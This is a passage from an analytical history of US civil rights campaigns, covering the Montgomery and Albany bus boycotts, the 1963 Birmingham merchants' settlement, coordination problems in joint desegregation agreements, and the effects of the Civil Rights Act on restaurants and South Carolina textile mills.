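Gray had sued the commissioners, the police chief, the state's Public Service Commission, the bus company and two of its drivers on behalf of four Black women. Three federal judges heard the case on 11 May, two days after Jones's order. On 5 June they ruled, two to one, that the laws requiring segregated buses in Montgomery violated the Constitution.

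The majority accepted that private businesses could choose their customers, but objected to the law enforcing segregation. The city ordinance gave bus drivers the powers of police officers, and the majority treated drivers who enforced the seating laws as officers of the state. The federal injunction therefore covered the company and its drivers as well as the police, as a report in Georgia Historic Newspapers (1956) explained. The judges suspended the injunction while the city appealed, so the company kept segregating its passengers under Jones's order for the next five months.

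On 13 November the Supreme Court upheld the decision. The same day a state judge banned the MIA's car pools at the city's request. The city argued that the car pools infringed the franchise of the bus company, which had itself tried to settle. The city also asked the Supreme Court to reconsider, and the justices refused on 17 December. The official papers reached Montgomery on 20 December, which Young gives as the date of the ruling itself. Integrated buses ran the next morning, and the company resumed full service on all routes, according to the King Institute.

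Historians dispute how much the boycott contributed to this result. Glennon argues that the courts desegregated the buses, and quotes Robert Carter, a lawyer in the case, who told him that without the law the boycott would have "fizzled out". The historian Lamont Yeakey, who interviewed people in Montgomery in 1976, concluded that the boycotters would have carried on even if they had lost in court. Both accounts may be biased, since Carter was a civil rights lawyer and the people Yeakey interviewed were looking back on a famous victory. The Supreme Court's papers support Glennon on one point, because they show that the justices voted unanimously to uphold *Flemming* on 13 January 1956, before Gray had filed his suit. Only the technical problem about a final judgment stopped them from doing so. The justices therefore probably did not need the boycott to persuade them.

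### Wanting to concede and being able to

Luders's disruption and concession costs predict what a firm wants to do, but not whether it is allowed to do it. By May 1956, Montgomery City Lines wanted to desegregate its buses but was not permitted to.

Only part of the law's effect on the company can be counted as a concession cost. The state statute set a fine of up to $500 for each offense and made each day a new offense. One such fine a day would have cost the company much less than the $3,000 it was losing in fares, although a court might have counted every bus separately. A firm can weigh a fine like any other expense, but not a court order it is bound to obey, and losing its franchise would have put the company out of business in the city.

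Defying the city might not have ended the boycott anyway. The plaintiffs in *Browder* wanted to ride integrated buses "without fear of arrest", and the company did not control the police. In the earlier formula, p (the chance that conceding would end the protest) was close to zero unless the city conceded too.

Predicting the outcome requires working out both costs for whoever has authority over the demand. In Montgomery that was the commission, which was a resister even though the bus company looked like an accommodator. The boycott hardly hurt the commission. When Gayle broke off talks in January, he said he didn't believe most white residents cared "one way or another" whether Black passengers came back (newspaper report reproduced in Newsela, 1956). White passengers paid higher fares, but voters had just removed one of the commissioners' colleagues for being too liberal on race, and the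 commissioners could have lost their own jobs by conceding.

Disrupting a firm that lacks the authority to concede can still work if the firm, or someone else the disruption hurts, passes the cost on to those with that authority. A group of white businessmen, the Men of Montgomery, tried to mediate. King later wrote that they and the MIA would have reached a settlement but for the city commission's "recalcitrance". He did not mention that an MIA mass meeting had rejected the businessmen's compromise proposals on 20 February. The businessmen's worries did not move the commission, and change came through the federal courts, which removed the ban on conceding and then required the company to concede. A federal statute later required the same of restaurants and hotels.

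### Albany

In Albany, Georgia, the city commission blocked businesses that tried to concede, including the bus company. WSB-TV (1962), an Atlanta station, filmed the company's buses running almost empty in January and February 1962. The company was losing money, so it asked the city for permission to integrate. The city refused, the company went bankrupt, and Albany had no public bus service for the next three years, according to SaportaReport. A boycott had also put a bus company out of business in Rock Hill, South Carolina.

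*Browder* had been law for more than five years by then. Its injunction applied only to Montgomery, but lawyers in 1956 already thought the principle applied everywhere. Albany's bus company might therefore have won if it had defied the city and gone to federal court. But a firm running out of money may not be able to wait for a judgment, and it would still have needed the city's goodwill afterwards, so the city had a veto in practice.

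The Albany boycott disrupted the public more than Montgomery's had, because white passengers lost their buses too. City leaders still refused to consider any of the movement's demands. Mayor Asa Kelley told WSB-TV that he most feared a federal injunction and the arrival of federal marshals. Police chief Laurie Pritchett took care to avoid both by arresting protesters on other charges, such as disorderly conduct, because arrests under the segregation ordinances might have brought in the federal government.

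## Birmingham 1963: how the merchants came to settle

Store owners in Birmingham, Alabama, were in much the same position as Albany's bus company. A boycott was costing them money, and the city government threatened to punish them if they conceded to end it. Birmingham's ordinances still required segregation. Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner who ran the police and fire departments, enforced them eagerly, and the city had closed all its parks to avoid integrating them.

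### The boycott of 1962

Early in 1962 students from Miles College, a small Black college on the edge of the city, asked business leaders to desegregate the stores and hire Black clerks. The talks failed. Frank Dukes, a Korean War veteran who led the students, then asked the Chamber of Commerce for figures on department stores, saying he needed them for a school project. Bhamwiki's *Selective Buying Campaign*, an entry in a local history encyclopedia, reports he learned that Black shoppers made about 25 percent of purchases and that the stores' profit margin was about 12 to 15 percent. The students concluded that the stores would lose their profits if Black customers halved their spending.

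That was too hopeful. Sales would fall by 12.5 percent, but the stores would also buy less stock. If a store spent 60 cents on stock for every dollar of sales, made a 12.5 percent profit on sales and could not cut its other costs, its profit would fall by 40 percent. Reports that some stores lost as much as 40 percent of their profits are therefore believable.

Alabama law banned boycotts, so the students called theirs a "selective buying campaign". They claimed that 80 percent of Black shoppers were taking part. One white merchant told Time not to ask how effective the boycott was: "Just tell us how the hell to get out of it." Pickets confronted Black shoppers who ignored the campaign, and in a few cases grabbed their purchases. Exaggerated rumors of these incidents kept white shoppers away from downtown too.

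Several stores took "whites only" signs off their drinking fountains, dressing rooms, restrooms and elevators, but none hired a Black clerk. The city commission threatened to revoke the business licenses of stores that broke the segregation ordinances. It also cut off city relief payments, most of which went to Black residents. Connor was running for governor that spring and had little reason to compromise.

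The merchants made another attempt before the 1963 campaign. According to Alabama News Center (2023), the prospect of demonstrations led Sidney Smyer, a property developer, to organize business leaders into the Senior Citizens Committee. After two meetings with Fred Shuttlesworth, the minister who led the local movement, and other Black leaders, downtown merchants agreed to remove or paint over their signs. David Vann, a white lawyer who later negotiated for the merchants, said in 1985 that the agreement failed because Connor had threatened to arrest the merchants if the signs came down (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *Eyes on the Prize; Interview with David Vann*). In May 1963 the merchants had to promise again to remove the signs.

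The merchants negotiated, made the lowest-cost concessions and then retreated, as Luders expects a vacillator to do. The boycott threatened a large part of a store's profits, but an owner who conceded could lose his license or go to jail. Almost any behavior short of full surrender would have fit this prediction, but Birmingham also allows a stricter test. A few officials imposed much of the concession cost, so the merchants should have become more willing to settle once those officials were losing power.

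### Two city governments

In November 1962 Birmingham's voters replaced the three-member city commission with a mayor and council, which abolished Connor's job. Vann, with Smyer's support, had organized the petition for the vote. He placed booths across the street from polling stations and collected about 12,000 names in roughly a day. Connor ran for mayor under the new system and lost to Albert Boutwell, a more moderate conservative.

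The old commissioners refused to leave office and went to court, so Birmingham had two governments for 37 days. On Tuesdays the commissioners met at nine to conduct city business, and after they left, the nine council members met to do the same.

Martin Luther King's organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), began its campaign on 3 April with sit-ins, marches and a boycott of downtown merchants, according to History Learning's *1963 Birmingham Campaign*. Local activists had already revived selective buying to catch the Easter shopping season. King thought the movement had made a mistake in Albany by marching on city hall instead of concentrating on the stores. Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Campaign* contrasts Albany, where the goal was to desegregate the whole city, with Birmingham, where most of the demands concerned downtown.

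Vann resented the timing, and so did some Black leaders who had worked to defeat Connor and wanted to give the new government a chance. One of King's strategists, Wyatt Tee Walker, later told Vann that the SCLC had seen this as its last chance to demonstrate against Connor, who was sure to do something that would help the movement.

### The children's marches

After a month of protest, many business leaders still believed the demonstrations "would fizzle in time", as one of their advisers wrote. That gave them little reason to concede.

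On 2 May the SCLC began sending schoolchildren, some as young as eight, to march. Connor's men used police dogs and fire hoses against the demonstrators. A Black businessman was on the telephone to Vann, complaining about King, when he saw the water roll a little girl down the street and hung up. Vann believed that this moment united the city's Black residents behind King. If he was right, the violence strengthened the boycott in Birmingham.

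The police were running out of places to put the children after filling the city and county jails and then a youth camp at the fairgrounds. Realtime1960s' *Full agreement reached in Birmingham*, a news report of 9 May, gives 2,400 arrests, while a summary of Andrew Young's recollections in the Tulane University Digital Library puts the number of students at about 3,500. The sheriff told the businessmen that he would next have to string barbed wire around Legion Field, the football stadium, and hold people there in the open, which he said would look bad on television.

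During five weeks of boycotts, sit-ins and marches, Birmingham businesses lost millions of dollars in sales, according to the historian Kevin Young. Some downtown businesses lost as much as half their sales. Black customers had accounted for only about a quarter of department store sales, so a store with losses that large must have lost many white shoppers as well.

One day a group of young marchers broke away and ran through the downtown shopping streets. King described a delegation of businessmen who rebuffed the federal mediator, then stepped outside to find Black people filling the sidewalks, streets and store aisles. The New Republic's *Celebrating Dr. King's Birthday* reports that within three days the merchants agreed to desegregate.

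### The secret talks

The mediator was Burke Marshall, the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. The SCLC also had its own route to the businessmen. Andrew Young, King's chief negotiator, recalled in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that he looked for a way to meet them as soon as he reached Birmingham and found it through the local Episcopal bishop. Vann remembered that a Sears vice president called and asked him to assemble a white committee to meet a Black one. Vann telephoned Arthur Shores, a Black civil rights lawyer, and the two groups met that night.

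Time's *Races* describes the talks as deeply secret because the white businessmen feared both economic and physical reprisals. Marshall attended nearly all the meetings. Negotiators took each day's results back to their own side, as unions and managers do. Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other cabinet members telephoned Birmingham to plead for a settlement.

The white negotiators asked the movement to concentrate on things the stores controlled. Birmingham had two governments, and neither could act effectively on schools, parks or the police. Within a few days King was speaking less about those and more about signs, lunch counters and jobs. Vann went through the stores' staff lists with the owners. One owner said his chief tailor, who was Black, had worked with his customers for years, and that they would think nothing of it if he began selling suits too. Vann found about seven stores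 that could hire or promote someone quickly.

On 8 May the movement was still asking for all charges against the demonstrators to be dropped and a committee to set a timetable for desegregating the schools and reopening the parks, according to Realtime1960s' *Tentative agreement reached in Birmingham*. The merchants could only recommend that the city drop the charges, but King would not settle while his supporters filled the jails. Vann recalled that Robert Kennedy arranged for the auto workers' union to lend about $300,000 as security for bail. The loan was in the names of Vann and another young lawyer, who took about seven years to clear it, partly because many demonstrators had given false names.

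### The terms of the settlement

The two sides reached an agreement on 10 May. Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Truce* reproduces the terms. Some deadlines ran from the end of the demonstrations that day, and others from the court order establishing the new city government. The table's dates for the second group are based on an assumed start of 23 May, when the new council took office after winning in court.

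| What the business leaders promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Desegregate fitting rooms | 3 days after the demonstrations: 13 May |
| Set up a committee on racial problems and employment, with its members named publicly | 15 days after the demonstrations: 25 May |
| Remove signs from washrooms, restrooms and drinking fountains | 30 days after the court order: 22 June |
| Begin desegregating lunch counters | 60 days after the court order: 22 July |
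| Employ at least one Black salesperson or cashier | 60 days after the court order: 22 July |

The agreement also included promises to continue "upgrading" Black employees and hold further meetings with Black leaders. The stores acted as a group, so no single merchant had to break with the others.

These deadlines are good evidence of what the merchants feared. They would not remove the signs or open the lunch counters until the courts had replaced the commission, whose threats had stopped them before. The new government was also segregationist, but the merchants evidently expected it to leave them alone.

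None of the businessmen wanted to announce the deal. Smyer finally said he would do it if nobody else would. He and King held separate press conferences. Vann and Andrew Young stood by to telephone each other and arrange a correction if Smyer or King said something the other side could not accept.

The promise about jobs nearly wrecked the settlement. The written terms mentioned only one clerk, but Vann remembered the promise as at least three for all of downtown. When someone in New York asked Shuttlesworth why he had settled for so few, he replied that he had meant three in every store.

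### Bombs, and how far the stores kept their promises

Art Hanes, the president of the old commission, called the business negotiators "weak-kneed quisling traitors". On the night of 11 May bombs exploded at the A. G. Gaston Motel, where the movement had announced the agreement, and at the home of King's brother. Black residents rioted and fought the police. President Kennedy put Army units near the city on alert. The business leaders stood by the agreement, and the riot probably made them more anxious to keep the peace.

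The movement also had to keep its side of the agreement. Shuttlesworth put out handbills urging children to boycott school and resume the demonstrations, and Vann telephoned Andrew Young in Atlanta to complain that this broke the agreement. Young flew in and agreed with him. By five o'clock King was on the motel balcony, persuading a courtyard full of students to go back to class. Vann thought this did a lot for King's credibility. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a firm gives in more readily to activists who can commit to stopping, and King had shown that he could hold his supporters to a deal.

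The stores carried out at least part of the bargain. According to Bhamwiki, they timed the desegregation of their lunch counters to coincide with the court-ordered desegregation of the city's schools. Violence continued after integration, and in September Klansmen bombed the 16th Street Baptist Church, where King had held his nightly meetings. The stores did not return to segregation, but it is much less clear how many Black clerks they hired. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Desegregation Settlement Reached* calls the reforms limited, which is fair because the stores could meet their hiring promise with a single cashier.

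### Three explanations

Young argues that the movement won by hurting the downtown elite, who then forced the politicians and police to accept integration. Smyer called it "a dollar-and-cents thing", and Connor later complained that he would have beaten King but for "those damn merchants". Neither man is an ideal witness, since Smyer was a segregationist explaining himself to other segregationists and would naturally plead business necessity, while Connor needed somebody to blame. But their accounts fit the events, because business leaders made the settlement while Connor and the rest of the old commission opposed it.

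Public opinion in 1963 makes it hard to argue that a wave of sympathy for the protesters forced the merchants to settle. In the better-known explanation, television pictures of dogs and hoses outraged Northern whites, who then pushed Washington to act. The marches did suit television. Vann recalled that they seldom went further than a block, which was enough to fill every network's evening news. But Andrews and Gaby find little change in public opinion during the first half of 1963, and Young points out that almost two-thirds of Americans opposed the March on Washington that August. That poll doesn't show that Northerners were indifferent, since people can dislike a march and still want the law it calls for.

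Marshall's earlier work in the city counts against a third explanation, that the federal government brought about the settlement. Andrews and Gaby report that he met Birmingham business owners in February 1962 to discuss the danger of protest and violence, but no settlement followed. No federal statute yet let him order a store to serve anyone. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Eyes on the Prize; Interview with Burke Marshall*, he later said that talking lunch-counter owners into behaving differently "just didn't work". Federal mediation succeeded only when the merchants were already losing a great deal of money. Even then, Washington helped with things the merchants could not do themselves, such as finding the bail money.

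Publicity and economic pressure are also hard to separate. Smyer was in Tokyo for a Rotary convention in May 1961 when local newspapers printed a photograph of a white mob beating Freedom Riders in Birmingham. Vann believed that this picture did as much as anything to convince Smyer that the city had to change. Alabama News Center calls the beatings a turning point for white business leaders, who saw that the violence was damaging the city's economic prospects. Such bad publicity is a disruption cost whether or not it changes how Northerners vote. The call from Sears may be another example, since a national retailer had customers in every state watching the news. The sociologist Aldon Morris, whom Andrews and Gaby cite, argues that the administration also encouraged Northern executives to put pressure on Birmingham's businesses.

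All three explanations give too little weight to the fall in the concession cost. In 1962 the merchants faced a damaging boycott while Connor was secure in office, and they made small changes that they could not sustain. By May 1963 the disruption was much greater and Connor would soon be out of office. Vann thought that the new government would have brought change without the demonstrations, though he had organized the vote that created it and had reason to think well of it. Connor's defeat alone cannot explain the timing, because he had lost the mayoral election before the marches began and the merchants still held out for another month. They settled about a week after children started marching, when the jails were full and it no longer looked sensible to wait for the protest to collapse.

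Luders's argument fits this well, because disruption costs rose and concession costs fell. But too much changed between 1962 and 1963 to tell from Birmingham how much each change mattered. The three explanations also partly concern different outcomes. Pressure on the stores best explains the local settlement, while the spread of protest to other cities matters more for the civil rights bill that Kennedy proposed in June.

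### Antipoverty money in 736 counties

If Young is right about Birmingham, disrupting businesses should move governments elsewhere too. *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, by Banerjee, Young and Schwartz, tests this with the War on Poverty, the federal programs President Johnson launched in 1964. A new federal office gave grants to local agencies, which residents, public officials, community groups and businesses were supposed to run together. The study covers federal antipoverty funding from 1965 to 1968 in all 736 counties of eight Southern states, where white business interests generally opposed such reforms.

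Counties with an active movement got nearly one and a half times as much antipoverty money as counties without one, and funding rose with the level of activity, according to the researchers' own summary in Jacobin, *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020). Protests that disrupted businesses helped to win funding, as did protests against government. Banerjee and colleagues also considered whether officials sent money where it would win votes or where the programs were most needed, and found that neither mattered much without pressure from an organized movement.

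The result extends the argument well beyond Birmingham, but it isn't independent support for Young's account of the city, since he is one of the study's three authors. A strong local movement could also have brought in money without frightening any business. Somebody had to set up an agency and apply for the grants, and people who could organize a boycott could probably do that too. Andrews, in *Social Movements and Policy Implementation*, had earlier studied poverty programs in Mississippi's counties from 1965 to 1971 and explained the movement's influence by its organization, resources and leadership. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare counties whose organizations were equally strong but differed in whether they had targeted businesses.

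## Joint settlements and the Civil Rights Act

Birmingham's stores settled as a group in 1963, and merchants in most other large Southern cities did the same. Owners who were willing to desegregate often wouldn't do it alone, because white customers who objected could walk to a segregated store down the street.

### Two stores on one street

Suppose protests cost two competing stores $3,000 a week each. If one store desegregates alone, the protest against it ends, but it loses white customers worth $4,000 a week. If both desegregate, each loses only $500 a week, because most of those customers stay when neither store offers a segregated counter.

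| | Store B stays segregated | Store B desegregates |
|---|---|---|
| **Store A stays segregated** | A loses $3,000, B loses $3,000 | A loses $3,000, B loses $4,000 |
| **Store A desegregates** | A loses $4,000, B loses $3,000 | A loses $500, B loses $500 |

If A's owner expects B to stay segregated, A does better by staying segregated too, because it loses $3,000 instead of $4,000. B's owner reasons the same way. So even if neither owner is stubborn or mistaken, both stores can keep losing $3,000 a week, although each would save $2,500 if they desegregated together.

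An agreement changes what each owner expects the other to do. If A's owner is confident that B will desegregate, A loses $500 by keeping the agreement and $3,000 by breaking it, since the protesters would still be outside. The agreement can therefore hold without penalties if the owners trust each other moderately. If q is the chance that B will desegregate, A's expected loss from desegregating is $4,000 − $3,500 × q, which is less than $3,000 whenever q is above about 29 percent.

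Trust is harder when there are more stores. Suppose there are six, and the loss falls to $500 only if all six move. Each owner must believe there is at least a 29 percent chance that all five others will follow through. If they decide independently, he must think each of the others is at least about 78 percent likely to follow through.

The table also omits the white customers who may leave A for B if A desegregates first. If they bring B $3,000 a week, B's gain cancels its losses from the protest, and it does better by staying segregated than by joining A and losing $500. A is in the same position, so each owner wants the other to go first, and a promise is no longer enough. Somebody has to make holding out more expensive. Protesters could do this by moving all their pickets to the last segregated store. Rivals in other industries, including AI developers asked to limit what they build,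 can face either version of the problem.

### Committees, secrecy and trial periods

In Atlanta and Jacksonville, organizers sent demonstrators to several downtown stores at once, according to Biggs and Andrews. This made a joint settlement easier to reach, because a store that nobody picketed would lose $500 by joining the settlement and nothing by staying out. Many owners at first expected the protests to die down, but in May 1960 one white manager admitted that "the end doesn't show the slightest inkling of being in sight".

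Nashville's six stores desegregated their counters at the same time that month, on a trial basis and with no press coverage beforehand. In Durham, North Carolina, nine establishments desegregated after local business and political leaders pressured them heavily. The chain managers in Austin who would not desegregate without locally owned stores cared which stores joined as well as how many, because even ten Northern chains desegregating together would have looked like outsiders imposing their ways.

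A formal committee usually negotiated the plan. There, owners could hear one another commit to a date, and no single store had to be seen bargaining with the movement. Mayors and council members often set up these committees, and members with some standing in the city could pressure a reluctant merchant. It also helped if the Black leaders in the negotiations were already in communication with white officials and businessmen.

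Keeping the plan out of the newspapers mainly protected the stores from organized opponents, because a Citizens' Council could not prepare a boycott against a change it had not heard about. White shoppers would also learn of the new policy by seeing a few people quietly eating lunch, which was less alarming than a week of headlines.

The trial period limited what an owner stood to lose if he had misjudged his customers. But it also made it easier for a store to back out, which the other five had to worry about. The threat of renewed sit-ins probably helped hold the group together, because the students would have come back if a store had returned to segregation.

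### Where local agreements frayed

In May 1963 students in Fayetteville, North Carolina, began picketing downtown businesses. Mayor Wilbur Clark favored desegregation but thought the decision belonged to the owners and refused to force them. On 14 June police made 140 arrests, and four days later Clark appointed a committee of Black and white residents. Andrews and Gaby report that by 19 July the committee had reached an agreement with the NAACP that ended the protests. By October four theatres and most of the restaurants and hotels had desegregated. This was a good result for a voluntary agreement, but white customers who wanted a segregated restaurant could still find one.

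St. Augustine, Florida, never reached a joint settlement. The mayor called the activists communists, the city restricted demonstrations, and contact between Black and white leaders broke down. A few businesses, including Woolworth's and the Howard Johnson, desegregated, while others refused.

Even a successful agreement covered only some businesses. A deal among variety stores left out nearby restaurants that competed for the same lunch trade, and Greensboro's merchants had complained about this in 1960. Extending the deal to restaurants brought in more owners who could refuse, and in Atlanta years of meetings with restaurant owners had failed. By November 1963 the resulting mix of integrated and segregated businesses was causing problems. Wright writes that businesses felt unfairly treated and that existing agreements were in danger of unraveling.

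### Persuasion from Washington

President Kennedy's administration tried to organize a much larger voluntary settlement. On 4 June 1963 Kennedy and Vice President Johnson met about 100 owners of hotels, restaurants and theatres. In a memo prepared for the meeting, Assistant Attorney General Louis Oberdorfer wrote that further protest was inevitable and that businesses could either desegregate "harmoniously and peacefully" or resist and wait for demonstrations and violence. In Luders's terms, the administration was trying to raise the owners' estimate of their disruption costs before protesters arrived.

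Kennedy also urged business leaders to use their influence over their companies' Southern establishments. A head office can solve the coordination problem within a chain by ordering every branch in a city to change on the same morning, but it can't order locally owned businesses nearby to do the same.

On 11 July the administration met the Business Council, a group of leading executives headed by Frederick Kappel of the telephone company AT&T. Kappel later told members that, in Attorney General Robert Kennedy's view, there had been substantial progress, but enough businesses still refused Black customers to "keep the pot boiling", so a federal law was necessary. The holdouts were also a problem for stores that had already conceded, because marches against one segregated restaurant could frighten shoppers away from the whole street.

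By the end of the year, an estimated 1,558 civic leaders, 134 business executives and 23 governors had attended these meetings. The National Restaurant Association and the president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to their members in support of desegregation. The Justice Department reported progress in 69 percent of Southern cities and none in the rest.

It is hard to tell how much of that progress came from the meetings. Between mid-May and the end of December the department also counted 2,062 civil rights demonstrations in 315 cities, not including the March on Washington, and many owners may have been responding to those. Officials did not expect persuasion to work in the most resistant parts of the South. They pursued persuasion alongside a bill partly because the bill might not pass, and partly because cities that desegregated early would show others that it could be done.

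### One rule for every business

Title II of the Civil Rights Act replaced the patchwork with a single rule for nearly every hotel, restaurant and theatre in the country. The big drug and variety chains had come to want such a rule. Wright reports that they privately told the administration that limited desegregation would prolong the uncertainty and could put the firms that complied at a competitive disadvantage. Businesses offered virtually no organized opposition when the House of Representatives debated Title II. Southern senators, however, fought the bill with the longest filibuster in the Senate's history, as Cook, Jones and colleagues note in *The Evolution of Access to Public Accommodations in the United States*.

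A law like this works like a joint settlement that every business must join. Store A no longer has to guess what Store B will do, since a federal court can order B to serve everyone. White customers can't avoid integration by shopping in the suburbs or the next town, because the same rule applies there. But this works only if the law covers small local businesses as well as large ones, which was uncertain in 1964.

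Congress had outlawed racial discrimination in public accommodations once before, in 1875. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1883, when it held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection gave Congress no authority over private firms. The 1964 Act therefore relied on Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states, so owners could now argue that their business was too local to fall under that power.

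The owner of the Heart of Atlanta Motel, which accepted only white guests, sued to stop enforcement of the Act. He claimed that Congress had exceeded its power over commerce, taken his property without compensation and forced him into servitude. According to FindLaw's summary of *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States*, the Supreme Court answered that the law merely regulated how he used his property in running a public business. Three-quarters of his guests were interstate travelers, so the motel's link to interstate commerce was clear.

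The Court decided *Katzenbach v. McClung*, a harder case, on the same day in December 1964. Ollie's Barbecue, a family restaurant in Birmingham, seated only white customers and sold Black customers food to take away. Its trade was mostly local, but nearly half the food it bought was meat its supplier had brought in from other states. The Court held that this was enough, because Congress could reasonably conclude that discrimination by many such restaurants together held back interstate trade.

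If Ollie's had won, restaurants like it could have stayed segregated and drawn white customers from competitors that had to obey the law. A lower court had accepted that Ollie's would lose a substantial amount of business if it served Black customers. It might have in 1963, but after the Supreme Court's decision, other restaurants could not lawfully offer a whites-only dining room to customers who left Ollie's.

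### How quickly businesses complied

The day after President Johnson signed the Act, Watts (1964) advised North Carolina law enforcement officials in a memo, *Civil Rights Act of 1964*, that the public accommodations title was already in force. Civil rights groups had begun testing it within minutes of the signing. Morrison's, the largest cafeteria chain in the South, announced that it would serve Black customers "rather than buck the Federal Government". In Fayetteville, the restaurant owners' association had not supported the law but agreed to obey it.

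Most resistance came from small towns and rural areas that had never seen a sit-in. One would expect this from Luders's argument, since protest had cost businesses there nothing and their owners had not watched a neighbor desegregate safely. In Enterprise, Mississippi, A. W. Richberg's café kept a partition between its white and Black customers. When the federal government sued, he renamed the white side the "Dixie Diner Club" and gave it bylaws, as Time's *Civil Rights* recounts. The Act exempted genuine private clubs, so this was an obvious way to try to evade it.

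The Justice Department brought 93 cases in the first three years, and private citizens brought many more. This was a small number for a law that covered businesses in every Southern town, so most owners must have complied without a lawsuit. By the early 1970s the courts were hearing cases about bowling alleys and skating rinks.

The speed suggests that many owners had mainly feared going first, but it does not prove it. Owners who hated the law also had reason to obey it, because they were likely to lose in court. Cities with earlier settlements also had less left to change.

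### Blaming the law

Morrison's announcement also let white customers blame the government instead of the company. A business that says the government left it no choice can desegregate without appearing to take the movement's side. Montgomery's bus company had tried this in 1956, when it cited a court ruling as its reason for ending segregated seating.

In *Social Meaning and Social Norms* (Lessig, 1996), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig describes how such cover works by comparing two ways of discouraging duels among gentlemen. A law that punishes duelists with jail makes dueling more dangerous, but a man who declines a challenge still looks like a coward. A law that bars duelists from public office gives him a respectable excuse, because he may be declining so that he can still serve his community. Onlookers can't tell whether he acted from duty or fear, so he loses less honor by refusing.

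Title II could do the same for a restaurant owner. In 1963 his white customers might have taken an integrated dining room as a sign of his sympathies, but in 1965 they might have assumed he was only obeying the law. This could help him even if a competitor across the street defied the Act, so this advantage is separate from that of knowing that every rival must follow the same rule.

### South Carolina's textile mills

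Textile mills, unlike restaurants, had no diners who might object to integration, but their managers might have wanted a legal justification to give white workers who objected. Title VII of the same Act banned employment discrimination from 1965. Heckman and Payner (1989), in *Determining the Impact of Federal Antidiscrimination Policy on the Economic Status of Blacks*, studied what happened next in South Carolina, where the labor department had recorded textile workers by race since 1910.

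| Year | Black production workers in textiles | Share of all production workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 3,723 | 4.0% |
| 1950 | 6,298 | 5.1% |
| 1960 | 5,640 | 4.7% |
| 1970 | 27,568 | 19.0% |

In the annual figures, the share stayed low and nearly flat from 1910 to 1964, through two world wars and the Depression, then suddenly began to climb in 1965. Title VII took effect that year, and a presidential order threatened government contractors with losing their contracts if they discriminated. South Carolina's mills sold about 5 percent of their output to the federal government.

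Heckman and Payner tested several other explanations for the change. Workers leaving farms do not explain it, because Black farm employment in the state fell by about 60,000 in the 1950s while Black manufacturing employment rose by only about 1,200. Better schooling does not explain it either. By 1960, roughly a quarter of Black South Carolinians in their twenties had as much education as white mill workers, even after adjusting for poorer schools, yet fewer than 5 percent of employed Black men and 1 percent of employed Black women worked in textiles.

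A shortage of labor is harder to rule out. The state's economy was booming in the mid-1960s, and the mills could no longer recruit many white workers from farms. Heckman and Payner object that earlier booms had not opened the mills to Black workers, and that Black employment jumped at the same time in counties with very different economies. In the 11 counties for which they modeled the change, Black textile employment rose by about 9,250 between 1965 and 1970. Their fuller model estimates that output, the number of mills, competition from other industries and defense contracts together accounted for only about 2,050 of the new jobs, including about 300 from defense contracts.

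They attribute most of the unexplained part to federal policy. That is reasonable given the timing, but an unexplained part this large could include the effects of anything else that changed across the state after 1964. They grant that employers may well have "seized on" the new laws to do what they already wanted. Separating the effect of the law from that of the labor shortage would require a case in which a similar law took effect when workers were plentiful.

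The historian Timothy Minchin thinks other accounts have exaggerated the labor shortage. In *Integrating the South's largest industry*, he emphasizes federal pressure and the Black workers who filed discrimination suits against nearly all of the major textile companies. If managers had only been waiting for an excuse to hire Black workers, so many lawsuits should not have been necessary. The suits do not rule out that motive entirely, because some managers may have welcomed an excuse to hire Black workers for the lowest jobs and then resisted promoting them.

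Wright notes that mill managers did not speak up for Title VII and declined to take part in federal hearings in Charlotte in 1967. Their silence is poor evidence of whether they wanted to integrate, because a manager who had campaigned for the law could hardly have told his white workers that it was forced on him. Their expectations are more informative. Many thought that Black workers would lower performance, so they did not secretly want to integrate. When the law made them test this forecast by hiring Black workers, they typically found no discernible difference in productivity.

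### Why businesses fought a change that paid

With few exceptions, stores and restaurants had likewise resisted the change both locally and nationally, though it proved good for business. Wright calls this a paradox.

The answer to the puzzle depends partly on what desegregation is compared with. In the two-store example, each store gains $2,500 a week by settling jointly but is still $500 worse off than before the protests. An owner who thought the students would soon give up could sensibly hold out for the old arrangement. Some of the later benefit came from ending the conflict. History News Network's review of Gavin Wright's *Sharing the Prize* quotes his view that settling the most contentious racial issues let Southern leaders "resume their pro-growth agenda". Wright also argues that serving everyone was good business in its own right.

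Owners may have misjudged their white customers, which would resolve the paradox. Many owners expressed surprise and relief after they desegregated, and Wright describes the whole episode as a case of businesses learning together. But the reassuring experience came largely from joint settlements. White shoppers in Nashville kept coming after six stores opened their counters together, which gave a merchant little evidence of what would have happened to one store acting alone.

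The other explanation is that the owners were right about the danger, but it threatened only a firm that desegregated alone. The demands of Austin's chain managers fit this well, as does the chains' warning to the administration about competitive disadvantage, which came after local settlements had already shown how mild the white reaction could be. But if owners had always known that desegregating together would cost them little, they should have asked for a law as soon as the sit-ins began to hurt, and instead they resisted one for years. The Greensboro store owner who feared a downtown "ghetto" was also worried about the whole district desegregating, not just his own store.

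Evidence from Washington, DC, suggests that even a joint change could be costly. A Supreme Court ruling in 1953 led the city's movie theatres to desegregate at about the same time. Gil and Marion (2022), in *Why Did Firms Practice Segregation?*, found that the theatres' revenues then fell relative to those of theatres elsewhere, a drop they attribute to prejudiced white customers. The change did not cover the whole local market, however, because the ruling applied only in Washington and white filmgoers could still go to segregated theatres across the river in Virginia.

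The two explanations fit together if owners were wrong about the cost of desegregating jointly but roughly right about the cost of doing it alone. Suppose the two store owners had believed that a joint settlement would cost each of them $3,500 a week instead of $500. They would have refused even a fully reliable agreement, because the protest was costing them only $3,000. Once they had corrected their estimate from other cities' experience, they would have wanted an agreement but still feared going first. The national chains followed roughly this sequence. In Wright's account, they accepted local settlements only after long and heavy losses, found that most white customers stayed, and then dropped their opposition to a federal law.

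## South Africa: leaving instead of conceding

A dime store in Greensboro could close its lunch counter during the sit-ins, but it could not move to another city. A multinational company can more easily escape a protest about its business in one country by selling that business and continuing to operate elsewhere. Luders's four-cell table leaves out exit, in which a firm ends the protest by leaving the disputed market or activity instead of changing its conduct there.

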